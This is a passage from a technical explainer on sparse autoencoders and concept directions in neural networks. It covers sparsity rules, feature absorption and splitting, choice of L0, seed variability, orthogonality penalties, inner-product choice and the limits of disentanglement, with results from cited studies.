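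| BatchTopK, $k = 2$ | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Thresholds of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0, 0 |

TopK allows $k$ active features on every input, however complicated. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so $k$ is only the average number of active features per input. One of their SAEs used a single feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others. With the same average number of active features, BatchTopK also reconstructed hidden states more accurately than TopK. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that after training, a BatchTopK SAE switches to one fixed threshold, so that an input's activations don't depend on the other inputs in the batch.

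A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. Because a threshold acts as an on-off switch, training has to use an approximate gradient. TopK and BatchTopK let the user set L0 directly, but with JumpReLU the user has to adjust a penalty coefficient and retrain until L0 is near the target.

### Few concepts per input or few concepts per class

All of these rules limit how many concepts are active on one input. Papers on concept bottleneck models also call a final layer "sparse" when its weights connect each output class to only a few concepts.

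Suppose a bird model has 112 attributes and 200 species, and each species' score uses only ten attributes. The final layer would then have 2,000 nonzero weights out of 22,400, and an average attribute would affect about 18 species. Overwriting one attribute would leave the other 182 or so scores unchanged, which makes the effect of an edit easy to trace. But all 112 attributes could still be active on the same photograph, and the activation for beak colour could still carry information about wing colour.

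The reverse can happen in an SAE, which may activate only 20 features per input while each of those features affects thousands of possible output words.

### Why sparsity can separate concepts

Good reconstruction isn't enough to identify concept directions. If a model represents concepts A and B along two directions in a plane, any two non-parallel directions in that plane can reconstruct the same states equally well.

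A preference for fewer active features can settle which pair to use. Suppose A and B vary independently and each occurs on 10% of inputs. Out of 100 inputs, 9 contain only A, 9 contain only B, 1 contains both and 81 contain neither. With one feature per concept, the number of active features over all 100 inputs is 9 + 9 + 2 = 20. Now suppose one feature points along A + B and the other along A − B. An input with only one of the concepts needs both features, and the total rises to 18 + 18 + 1 = 37. (This count allows negative activations, to keep the example short.)

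Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues confirmed this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using artificial data with four concepts whose directions they knew. The first concept occurred in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with an L1 penalty recovered all four directions. When they changed the data so that the second concept occurred only with the first, the SAE stopped representing those two concepts separately.

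### Absorption

An example with words shows the cause. Suppose a language model represents "starts with E" and "elephant" along perpendicular directions, and take 100 words that start with E, 10 of which are "elephant". With one feature per concept, each "elephant" activates two features and each of the other words activates one, for a total of 20 + 90 = 110 activations. The SAE can reduce this to 100 with no loss in reconstruction if the "elephant" feature writes both directions and the "starts with E" feature stays off on "elephant".

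Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. They proved that, for a pair of concepts like this, the L1 penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, while the reconstruction stays perfect. The proof allows feature directions of any length, whereas SAE training usually fixes the length at 1. With that constraint, absorption still lowers the sum of the activations on "elephant" from 2 to about 1.41.

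Absorption makes edits misleading. Switching off the "starts with E" feature does nothing on "elephant" because the feature is already off there, while switching off the "elephant" feature removes information about both the animal and the first letter. The two feature directions also have a cosine of 0.71, although the model's own directions are perpendicular. This mismatch is one reason to try an orthogonality penalty against absorption.

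Chanin and colleagues found a case like this in Gemma-2-2B. In an SAE with an L0 of 59, one feature detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.) This S feature stayed off on the word "short", and a feature specific to that word came on instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a linear probe for S, but it activated about five times as strongly as the S feature usually does, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the hidden state. Setting the "short" feature to zero weakened the model's preference for the right first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After the researchers took the probe's direction out of the "short" feature, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

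They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common at lower L0 and in larger dictionaries. Their measured rate probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main feature is completely off. In the artificial data, weaker absorption appeared even when, 5% of the time, the second concept occurred without the first. The first concept's feature then had an activation of 0.67 when both concepts were present and 1 when the first was alone.

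### Splitting and composition

A concept can also split between features. In another SAE of the same model, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. This is less of a problem than absorption, since both features are easy to identify, but an edit to "starts with L" has to change both. Splitting also became more common as L0 fell.

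In composition, a single feature stands for a combination of concepts. For example, suppose a set of 100 pictures contains 25 each of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. If the SAE has features for red, blue, square and circle, each picture activates two of them, for a total of 200 activations. If it instead has a feature for each of the four combinations, each picture activates only one, for a total of 100. The second dictionary is sparser with the same number of features, but it has no feature for red, even though colour and shape vary independently in these pictures.

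Sparsity therefore does not always separate independent concepts. It separated A and B because they were rare and mostly occurred alone, whereas every picture here has both a colour and a shape. A larger dictionary also makes it easier to learn combinations instead of separate concepts, since ten colours and ten shapes need only 20 features when represented separately but 100 when each combination has its own feature.

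Turning a red square blue in the sparser dictionary requires switching off "red square" and switching on "blue square". Raising "blue circle" instead would also add a circle. Features such as "red square" and "red circle" have a cosine of 0.5 because they share a colour. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses this kind of overlap to measure composition by averaging each feature's highest cosine with any other feature. The measure is indirect, since a model may store related concepts along similar directions anyway.

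### What happens when L0 is too low or too high

Absorption and composition reduce the number of active features without worsening reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) showed that mixing concepts can also improve reconstruction when L0 is too low.

They used artificial data, so they knew the true L0, the average number of concepts present per input. The smallest dataset had five concepts with perpendicular directions. Each occurred on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2, and the first concept had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. The researchers then started another SAE with the correct directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from those directions, and the features for the other four concepts each took on part of the first concept's direction. When the correlation was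 −0.4, those features took on a negative component of that direction instead.

A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose an SAE has two features but can activate only one per input, and that 40% of inputs contain A alone, 40% contain A and B, and 20% contain neither. If the active feature points along A, it misses B on 40% of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.4. If it points partly towards B, with 0.6 parts A to 0.4 parts B, the error on A alone rises from 0 to 0.31, but the error on A and B together falls from 1 to 0.08. The average error falls to 0.15. In this example, the SAE could reduce the error to zero by keeping the first feature along A and using the second for A and B together, which would be absorption.

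A more general theorem in the paper predicts mixing whenever some inputs contain more concepts than the SAE can activate, even if the concepts are uncorrelated. But the five-concept experiment showed no mixing at zero correlation. The theorem assumes an encoder and decoder that share weights and have no offsets, so it may not describe trained SAEs exactly.

A larger dataset had 50 concepts with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, every feature mixed several concepts. With an L0 of 18, some features also mixed concepts, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions. Papers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the SAE with mixed features would have looked better here.

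Starting with too low an L0 was also harder to correct than starting with one that was too high. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features, but when they began at 2 and raised it to 11, many features stayed wrong.

### Finding the right L0 without knowing the concepts

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the dictionary by measuring the average absolute cosine over all pairs of feature directions. If two features stand for perpendicular concepts but each also contains 0.3 of the same third concept, their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. Since mixing occurs both below and above the true L0, the average cosine should be lowest near the true value. In the 50-concept data, it was lowest at an L0 of 11. This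 remained roughly true when the researchers put the 50 concepts into 40 dimensions, where the true directions had to overlap.

The average cosine similarity between features is useful for choosing L0 only if training doesn't target it directly. An orthogonality penalty lowers this average at any L0, so a low value is then much weaker evidence that L0 is right.

The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few features, tested on more than 100 tasks, also performed best around an L0 of 200. Most of the public SAEs the researchers checked had an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

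The evidence is less clear about how high L0 should be. In one layer of Gemma, the average cosine was almost flat over a wide range of L0, so it was useful for ruling out very low values but not for picking the best one. There may be no single best value, because at an L0 of 750 some features seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, possibly because JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold.

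An L0 of 200 is also well above what Chanin and colleagues found best for first letters in Gemma-2-2B. Their cleanest features came from SAEs with an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. They looked for one feature per letter, while the later study let a classifier combine several features on a much wider range of tasks. In the first-letter tests, features at low L0 gave few false alarms but missed many cases, while features at high L0 missed few cases but gave many false alarms. The best setting may therefore depend on the concept and on which kind of error matters more. Chanin and colleagues warn against reading an optimal L0 from their results, because the results varied by letter.

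### Different random seeds find different features

If sparsity led to one correct set of concepts, SAEs trained on the same data should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights, then matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were matched to the same feature, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

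On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30%. Training more SAEs increased the share of features with a match, but slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features still had no match in any of the others.

Many unmatched features had a clear meaning, although shared features were easier to interpret on average. For example, one unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An SAE can therefore lack a feature for a concept that another SAE trained on the same data has.

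Agreement between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Raising $k$ reduced agreement, so a user who raises L0 to avoid mixing may get features that are less repeatable. Agreement doesn't prove that features are correct, because if absorption lowers the training loss, the same absorbed feature may appear with every seed.

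### Editing the units of a sparse language model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, because increasing a feature that mixes several concepts affects all of them at once. They didn't test this, and Mueller and colleagues' comparison of Top-K and ReLU SAEs can't show whether it's true, because the two designs differed in more than sparsity.

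An alternative is to make the language model itself sparse. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained models with up to 24 layers and applied TopK to the hidden state in all but the last two layers, so that only 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 numbers could be active at a time. Since the units are the model's own, there is no reconstruction error and no question of whether a separate SAE failed to find a concept. Each unit is one coordinate of the hidden state, so the units' directions are exactly perpendicular.

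This made the models considerably less capable. In the largest pair of models, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy fell from 64% to 33% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 37% to 28% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, though the paper describes the differences in accuracy as just a few points. Guessing would get about 25% on either. Prediction got worse with fewer active units. In the smallest model, perplexity was 14.67 without TopK, 16.13 with 64 active units and 18.75 with 8.

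To test steering, the researchers chose units that responded to words with similar meanings and labelled them by hand. They added between 5 and 30 to one unit at every position while the model continued "Once upon a time,". The paper shows one text for each of four units:

- The "history" unit produced a readable passage about Greeks and Romans.
- The "science" unit produced a story about scientists.
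- The "number" unit produced a string of number words that made no sense.
- The "work" unit produced repetitive sentences about a power plant and an engine.

These samples show that changing one unit can change the topic, but not how often this works or what else changes, because the researchers didn't score the texts or measure other concepts. They also didn't compare the results with steering an ordinary model or try different values of $k$.

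TopK can add a side effect to an edit. The paper describes editing a unit by changing its value before TopK is applied. If the unit wasn't already among the 64 largest, raising it into the top 64 pushes out the weakest active unit. This happens even when the directions are perpendicular, because TopK limits how many units can be active.

### An audit of 65,536 features

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored every feature in an SAE for how interpretable and steerable it was. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors. An automatic tool labeled each feature with the best fit from a list of 1,197 visual concepts, and they used the quality of that fit as the feature's interpretability score.

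To measure steerability, they used LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They gave it a blank white image, set one feature to a high value and asked for a one-word description. The score was the similarity in meaning between the answer and the feature's name. For example, raising a feature named "dishwasher" made the model answer "dishwasher", but raising one named "rubble" made it answer "shadow".

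They called a score high if it was above the average for all features:

| | High steerability | Low steerability |
|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 18.84% | 19.87% |
| Low interpretability | 25.03% | 36.26% |

Only about 19% of features scored above average on both interpretability and steerability, and scoring above average doesn't mean a feature is good enough for practical use. If the two scores were unrelated, about 17% of features would be above average on both. Features with above-average interpretability were therefore only slightly more likely than the rest to have above-average steerability (49% compared with 41%).

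Many concepts also had no feature. The SAE covered 96% of the 1,197 visual concepts but only 55–73% of the concepts in two larger lists related to its training images, even though it had far more features than either list had concepts.

Kulkarni and colleagues then kept the 30,000 features with the best combined scores and added a small concept bottleneck for the concepts on a user's list that were missing. No more than five of the added concepts could contribute to the reconstruction of any one image. With LLaVA, the average steerability score on the white-image test rose from 0.203 to 0.250:

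| Features | Interpretability | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Discarded features | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Kept features | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| Added concepts | 0.323 | 0.219 |

Most of the gain came from discarding features that had scored badly on the same kind of test, so it doesn't show that the remaining features became easier to steer. The added concepts did score higher than the average original feature, which suggests that labels helped. Steerability rose much less with a second language model (from 0.177 to 0.189) and with an image generator (from 0.654 to 0.664). As with the sparse language models, the tests measured only whether the target concept appeared, not whether other concepts changed.

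### What to vary and what to watch

BatchTopK makes it easy to compare sparsity levels because the user can set L0 directly. For a model like Gemma-2-2B, values of 50, 100, 200 and 400 would cover the ranges that were best for single first-letter features and for combinations of features. It makes sense to hold the dictionary size fixed during this comparison and vary it separately, since a larger dictionary increases absorption and reduces agreement between seeds. If L0 changes during training, it should start high and come down.

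Reconstruction error is a poor guide for choosing L0. A sharp rise in the average cosine at low L0 is a better warning, if there is no orthogonality penalty. Labelled examples give more direct evidence about the concepts someone wants to edit. Absorption doesn't show up in the examples that activate a feature most strongly, so one also needs to check examples where the concept is present but the feature is off. If another feature is active in those examples and points partly along a linear probe for the concept, it has probably absorbed the concept. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a version of this test that requires no edits, so it also works in late layers. One can check for splitting by adding a second feature to the classifier. Chanin and colleagues treated an F1 increase of more than 0.03 as a sign that the concept was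 split.

These checks narrow the choice, but the user should base the final decision on an edit-effect table for each L0. If an edit works with only one seed, the user can still use that SAE, but shouldn't credit the result to the level of sparsity.

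## What orthogonal directions can and cannot guarantee

Orthogonality penalties act on the angles between concept directions, which affect how far an edit to one concept disturbs the reading of another.

### How an edit reaches another concept

Suppose the rest of the network reads each concept by taking the dot product of the hidden state $h$ with that concept's direction, a vector of length 1. Adding $\alpha d_1$ to the state changes the second concept's reading by

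$$d_2 \cdot (h + \alpha d_1) - d_2 \cdot h = \alpha \, (d_1 \cdot d_2).$$

For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is 0.5, adding 2 along the first direction raises the first reading by 2 and the second by 1. This interference does not depend on the state $h$, so it is the same on every input, and it is zero when the directions are orthogonal.

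Orthogonality isn't the only cure. One can keep the overlapping directions and write along a different vector, chosen so that it moves the first reading by 1 and the second by 0. With a cosine of 0.5, that vector is

$$v = \frac{d_1 - 0.5\, d_2}{0.75}.$$

If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5, the dual vector $(d_1 - 0.5\,d_2)/0.75$ has a dot product of (1 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 1 with $d_1$ and (0.5 − 0.5) / 0.75 = 0 with $d_2$. It is about 1.15 times as long as $d_1$. The dual vector gets longer as the overlap grows, reaching 2.3 times the length of $d_1$ at a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 times at 0.99. Adding a longer vector disturbs the state more, including any concepts left out of the calculation.

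Writing along such a vector was a mistake in the earlier example with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), because the readout there recovered the activations exactly instead of taking dot products with the directions. In both cases, an edit to one concept leaves another unchanged if it writes along a vector perpendicular to the one used to read the other concept.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that this rule barely constrains the angles between writing vectors. Take a set of nearly perpendicular vectors $c_1, c_2, \dots$ and two more vectors, $p$ and $q$, nearly perpendicular to those and to each other. Let concept $i$ write along $c_i + 3p$ and read along $c_i + 3q$. Any two writing vectors then have a cosine of about 0.9, because they share the large component $3p$. But every reading vector is nearly perpendicular to $p$, so each concept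 can be read almost exactly, and editing one barely changes the readings of the others.

This arrangement requires long vectors. Garg and colleagues also proved that if every reading and writing vector has length close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each concept's two vectors must nearly coincide, and the vectors of different concepts must be nearly perpendicular. SAE training usually fixes the lengths of decoder directions but not encoder directions. A high cosine between two decoder directions therefore doesn't prove that edits to them interfere, which is one argument for penalising the encoder and decoder together.

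### More features than dimensions

Dual vectors stop working when there are too many features. The dual vector for one feature has to be perpendicular to all the other features' directions, and if those span the space, only the zero vector qualifies. For example, if three directions in a plane are 120° apart, no nonzero vector in that plane is perpendicular to two of them.

No other choice of reading and writing vectors can remove the interference either. With $m$ features and $n$ dimensions, an $m \times m$ table can record how much each reading changes per unit of each edit. Without interference, the table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank would be $m$. But every edit and every reading passes through a state with $n$ numbers, so the table's rank is at most $n$, and some interference must remain when $m > n$.

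The Welch bound, a result from coding theory, gives the smallest possible overlap. For $m$ vectors of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, with $m > n$, it is

$$\text{average of } (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 \text{ over all pairs } i \neq j \;\ge\; \frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}.$$

The hidden state of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, which gives these minimum values:

| Features | Root-mean-square cosine | Squared spillover per unit edit, summed over all other features |
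|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,608 | 0.015 | 1.0 |
| 16,384 | 0.019 | 6.1 |
| 65,536 | 0.020 | 27.4 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.021 | 454 |

With 65,536 features, an edit of strength 1 changes a typical other reading by about 0.02. But the squared changes across all 65,535 other readings add up to at least 27 on average, compared with 1 for the intended change. Separate reading vectors don't lower this minimum, because the rank argument still holds whenever each feature's own reading responds with strength 1.

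An orthogonality penalty can't reduce the average overlap between a dictionary's features far below that of random directions. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/2,304, or 0.000434, and the minimum average for 65,536 features is 0.000419, only about 4% lower. The penalty can remove overlap that training has added beyond the random level, such as the overlap between a "red square" and a "red circle" feature.

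A low average can also hide severe overlap between particular features. Four directions in a plane at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° have an average squared cosine of 1/3, the minimum for four directions in a plane. Two directions at 0° and two at 90° have the same average, but they form two pairs of exact duplicates, and nobody could edit one member of a pair without the other. Anyone reporting a low average should therefore also report each feature's highest cosine with any other.

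### Why small overlaps matter less when few features are active

A change of 0.02 in a reading does no harm if the next step sets small readings to zero. Many SAEs do this with a threshold, and a ReLU unit in a neural network can do it with a negative bias. A threshold can fail when many features are active, because their interference adds up.

Suppose each active feature has strength 1, a feature counts as active if its reading exceeds 0.5, and the overlaps behave like random numbers with a typical size of 0.02. With 20 active features, the combined interference in another feature's reading is typically about 0.09. The threshold is more than five times that, so false activations would almost never occur among 65,536 features. With 200 active features, the typical interference is 0.29, and about 2,700 inactive features would cross the threshold. A trained encoder can do better than this simple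 method, for example by assigning overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together.

Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions are needed to read all features to within a fixed error when at most $k$ of $m$ are active. With linear readers, a number proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and they proved that it can't be much smaller. Doubling the number of active features therefore requires roughly four times as many dimensions, while the total number of features can grow exponentially with the dimensions. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the whole state needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions. Adding a threshold to each linear reader, through an offset and an activation function, removes small errors but doesn't significantly change the number of dimensions needed.

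Thresholds also protect less against strong edits. Mueller and colleagues set features to five times their normal maximum. At that strength, an overlap of 0.1, which is harmless in ordinary use, changes another feature's reading by half a normal maximum. Thresholds don't protect features that are already active, because their readings are above the threshold before the edit.

### Decomposing the state before editing it

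An alternative to making directions perpendicular is to work out which concepts make up a state and remove only the unwanted ones. *PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a state that means "red apple". Suppose the state is the sum of a "red" direction and an "apple" direction with a cosine of 0.5. The reading along "red" is 1.5, because "apple" contributes 0.5. Orthogonal projection, a common way to erase a concept, subtracts everything that lies along the concept's direction. Here it would subtract 1.5 times "red", and the reading along "apple" would fall to 0.75. A state containing only "apple" would give 1, so the edit has also weakened "apple". If we first find that the state contains one unit of each concept, we can subtract one unit of "red" and leave "apple" intact.

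With more concepts than dimensions, infinitely many combinations produce the same state. Luo and colleagues choose a sparse one. They built a dictionary of 40,000 concept directions, one for each of the most frequent words in a large collection of English text, by having GPT-4 write about 30 short passages for each word and recording the hidden states. For each new state, their method finds the coefficients $c$ that minimise

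$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|h - Dc\|^2 + \alpha\left(\tau \|c\|_1 + \tfrac{1-\tau}{2}\|c\|^2\right),$$

where the columns of $D$ are the concept directions, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\tau$ sets how much of it goes to the sum of absolute values, which favours sparsity. It then sets the coefficients of unwanted concepts to zero and adds back whatever the dictionary couldn't explain.

The researchers used this edit to make LLaMA2-7B-Chat respond more safely to prompts designed to elicit harmful text. To check for side effects, they applied the same edit while the model answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell from 43.4% to 37.1%. It fell further with two other edits, to 34.1% with orthogonal projection and to 29.0% with subtracting a fixed multiple of the direction. On the larger LLaMA2-13B-Chat, accuracy fell only from 54.9% to 54.1%.

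The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of decomposition, because the two simpler methods removed only the direction for "harmful", while PaCE removed up to 50 concepts. In a test of PaCE's components, moving from a small dictionary of emotions to a decomposition over 10,000 concepts raised the safety score from 50.2% to 57.6%. A later step, removing the top 50 concepts, raised it from 65.1% to 76.5%. PaCE also depends on a good dictionary. If "apple" were missing, the decomposition could attribute part of the apple concept to "red" and remove too much.

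### Angles depend on the inner product

All of these calculations use the ordinary dot product, but training a language model doesn't single it out as the right way to measure angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) explains why using the model's last step, which scores each possible next word by the dot product of the final hidden state with a vector for that word. These scores determine the probabilities.

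Suppose the difference between the vectors for female and male words is (1, 1), and the difference between French and English words is (1, −1). These differences are perpendicular. If we double the first coordinate of every word vector and halve the first coordinate of every final state, every score stays the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the two differences are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6.

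Unlike the angle between two writing vectors, the dot product of a writing vector with a reading vector doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the two kinds of vector transform in opposite ways. If a change of coordinates doubles one coordinate of the state, it doubles that coordinate of a writing vector and halves it in a reading vector, so their dot product stays the same. The size of the interference, which this dot product measures, therefore stays the same too.

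Yao and colleagues also identify places in a language model where ordinary angles are arbitrary. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, compares vectors called queries and keys. Applying any invertible transformation to the queries and a compensating one to the keys leaves the model's output unchanged, so we can't infer anything about what the model computes from whether two query directions are perpendicular. Some models restrict which transformations are possible, but the conclusion still holds. These transformations don't affect the hidden state passed between layers. In an SAE, the reconstruction error also ties the analysis to ordinary lengths and angles.

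Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product so that unrelated concepts are perpendicular. They call two concepts causally separable if one can vary each freely without the other. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian don't, because a word can't be in both target languages. A causal inner product gives zero for every causally separable pair. The researchers estimate one from the covariance matrix $C$ of the word vectors across the whole vocabulary:

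$$\langle u, v \rangle = u^\top C^{-1} v.$$

This undoes the stretching in the example. If the two coordinates of the original word vectors were uncorrelated and had equal variance, doubling the first coordinate multiplies its variance by 4. The formula then divides the product of the first coordinates by 4, giving 4/4 − 1 = 0, so the differences are perpendicular again.

The estimate assumes that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept gives little information about a separable one. Even then, a family of inner products meets the conditions, and the researchers picked the simplest. Under the chosen inner product, each concept's reading and writing vectors coincide in the transformed space. The theory also predicts that adding a concept's writing vector will change that concept and leave separable ones unchanged.

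They tested this on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts, and most pairs of concept vectors were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product. Adding the male-to-female vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but didn't change that of "King" relative to "king". For the prompt "Long live the", a strong enough edit made "queen" the most likely next word. These edits changed the final hidden state, which the model uses only to score possible next words. The researchers say their work doesn't cover earlier layers, where most edits take place.

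The near-perpendicular pairs may also be weak evidence. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a 2024 critique, argues that such orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Some of it is expected by chance, since two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Any set of linearly independent directions is also mutually perpendicular under some inner product, so orthogonality is meaningful evidence only if the researchers chose the inner product without using the directions they were testing.

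### Does generalisation require right angles?

There is also an argument that a model needs perpendicular directions if it is to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider a fixed network that turns images into vectors, and linear classifiers that read one concept each. The classifiers see only some combinations of concepts during training. The researchers require three things:

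- The space has room for every combination, so that the classifiers could in principle label each one correctly.
- Classifiers trained on any permitted subset of combinations label all the others correctly.
- Retraining on a different permitted subset gives exactly the same probabilities.

When each concept has two values and the classifiers are trained by gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss, each image's vector must provably be a sum of one vector per concept, and the shifts caused by changing different concepts must be perpendicular. The proof covers training on any subset with one more than half of all combinations of concept values, and on small subsets made of one combination plus every combination that differs from it in a single concept.

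Perpendicular concept directions can help a classifier handle a combination missing from its training set, as an example with four kinds of picture shows. "Cat indoors" is at the origin. Changing the cat to a dog adds $u_1$, and moving the scene outdoors adds $u_2$, both of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5. A classifier with weights $u_1 - 0.5u_2$ would separate dogs from cats correctly in all four pictures. But suppose the training set contains only the dog in both settings and the cat indoors. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, which here crosses $u_1$ at its midpoint, where the projection onto $u_1$ is 0.5. The unseen picture, a cat outdoors, also has a projection of 0.5, so it lies on the boundary and the classifier doesn't assign it to either class. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ were perpendicular, its projection would be 0 and it would be classified as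 a cat.

The concepts in this example can still be read despite their overlap, but the overlap causes the usual training method to produce a poor classifier when the training set is unlucky. The theorem is therefore about which classifiers training will produce, and it assumes that every permitted subset gives identical probabilities, which the researchers call an idealisation. They also proved the converse in the same setting, that the classifiers generalise if the vectors are sums of perpendicular parts. A penalty that produced right angles without this additive structure wouldn't meet that condition.

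Existing image models only partly meet the conditions. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of one vector per concept explained 40–60% of the relevant variance, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between shifts for different concepts was 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models with a more additive structure were also more accurate on unseen combinations. That correlation fits the theorem but doesn't show that imposing the structure would improve a model. None of these measurements involved an edit.

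In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the directions for independent concepts cannot all be perpendicular. For example, if three concepts can vary independently but the model represents them in two dimensions, no inner product makes all three directions perpendicular. They still assume that the concepts' contributions to the state add together, but no longer assume that those contributions are perpendicular.

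On this account, the ideal edit for each input is the difference between its current state and a state that expresses the target concept fluently. This difference is the axis of the cylinder. A steering vector estimated from many examples usually points slightly away from the axis, and the sideways part can help or hinder the target concept, depending on its direction. One can calculate the size of the sideways part but not which sideways directions help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same state. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, sum to zero, so activations of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) give the same vector.

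The researchers steered Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat towards 100 concepts. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, the target concept needed a stronger edit to appear, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. If the axis determined how an input responds, inputs with similar axes should need similar edit strengths, but the correlation across pairs of inputs was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. This agrees with their hypothesis, though a noisy measure of edit strength, or later layers that respond differently to each input, would also produce a correlation near zero.

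The two arguments are compatible because they concern different numbers of concepts. The theorem requires at least as many dimensions as concepts, and a network with thousands of dimensions could keep a few hundred important concepts perpendicular while thousands of others overlap. Right angles among a short list of concepts to edit are therefore a more realistic goal for a penalty than right angles across a whole dictionary, though the listed concepts would still overlap with the unlisted ones.

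### Independence does not identify the concepts

Even perfectly perpendicular directions with unrelated activations may be the wrong ones. Suppose the colour and size of objects in a set of pictures vary independently, each following a standard normal distribution, and a network represents them along perpendicular directions. Now rotate both directions by 45°. The new activations are

$$\frac{\text{colour} + \text{size}}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\text{colour} - \text{size}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

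The rotated activations are also independent and normally distributed, and the rotated directions are still perpendicular. An orthogonality penalty and a decorrelation penalty would both be zero before and after the rotation, but after it, every edit to one activation changes both colour and size.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the problem extends beyond normal distributions. Any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density can be transformed in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the overall distribution stays the same. A method that uses only the data can't identify the true set of factors without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

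They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors, such as shape, size and position. The models were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Most had a penalty meant to make those numbers independent. The random seed and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of penalty, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

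The models in their experiments produce a mean and a spread for each number in the representation, and draw a random sample from the resulting distribution during training. As the decorrelation penalty grew stronger, the samples generally became less correlated, but the means, which people use as the representation after training, became more correlated. The exception was a method that penalised correlation between the means directly. So a penalty should act on the same activations that someone will later read and edit.

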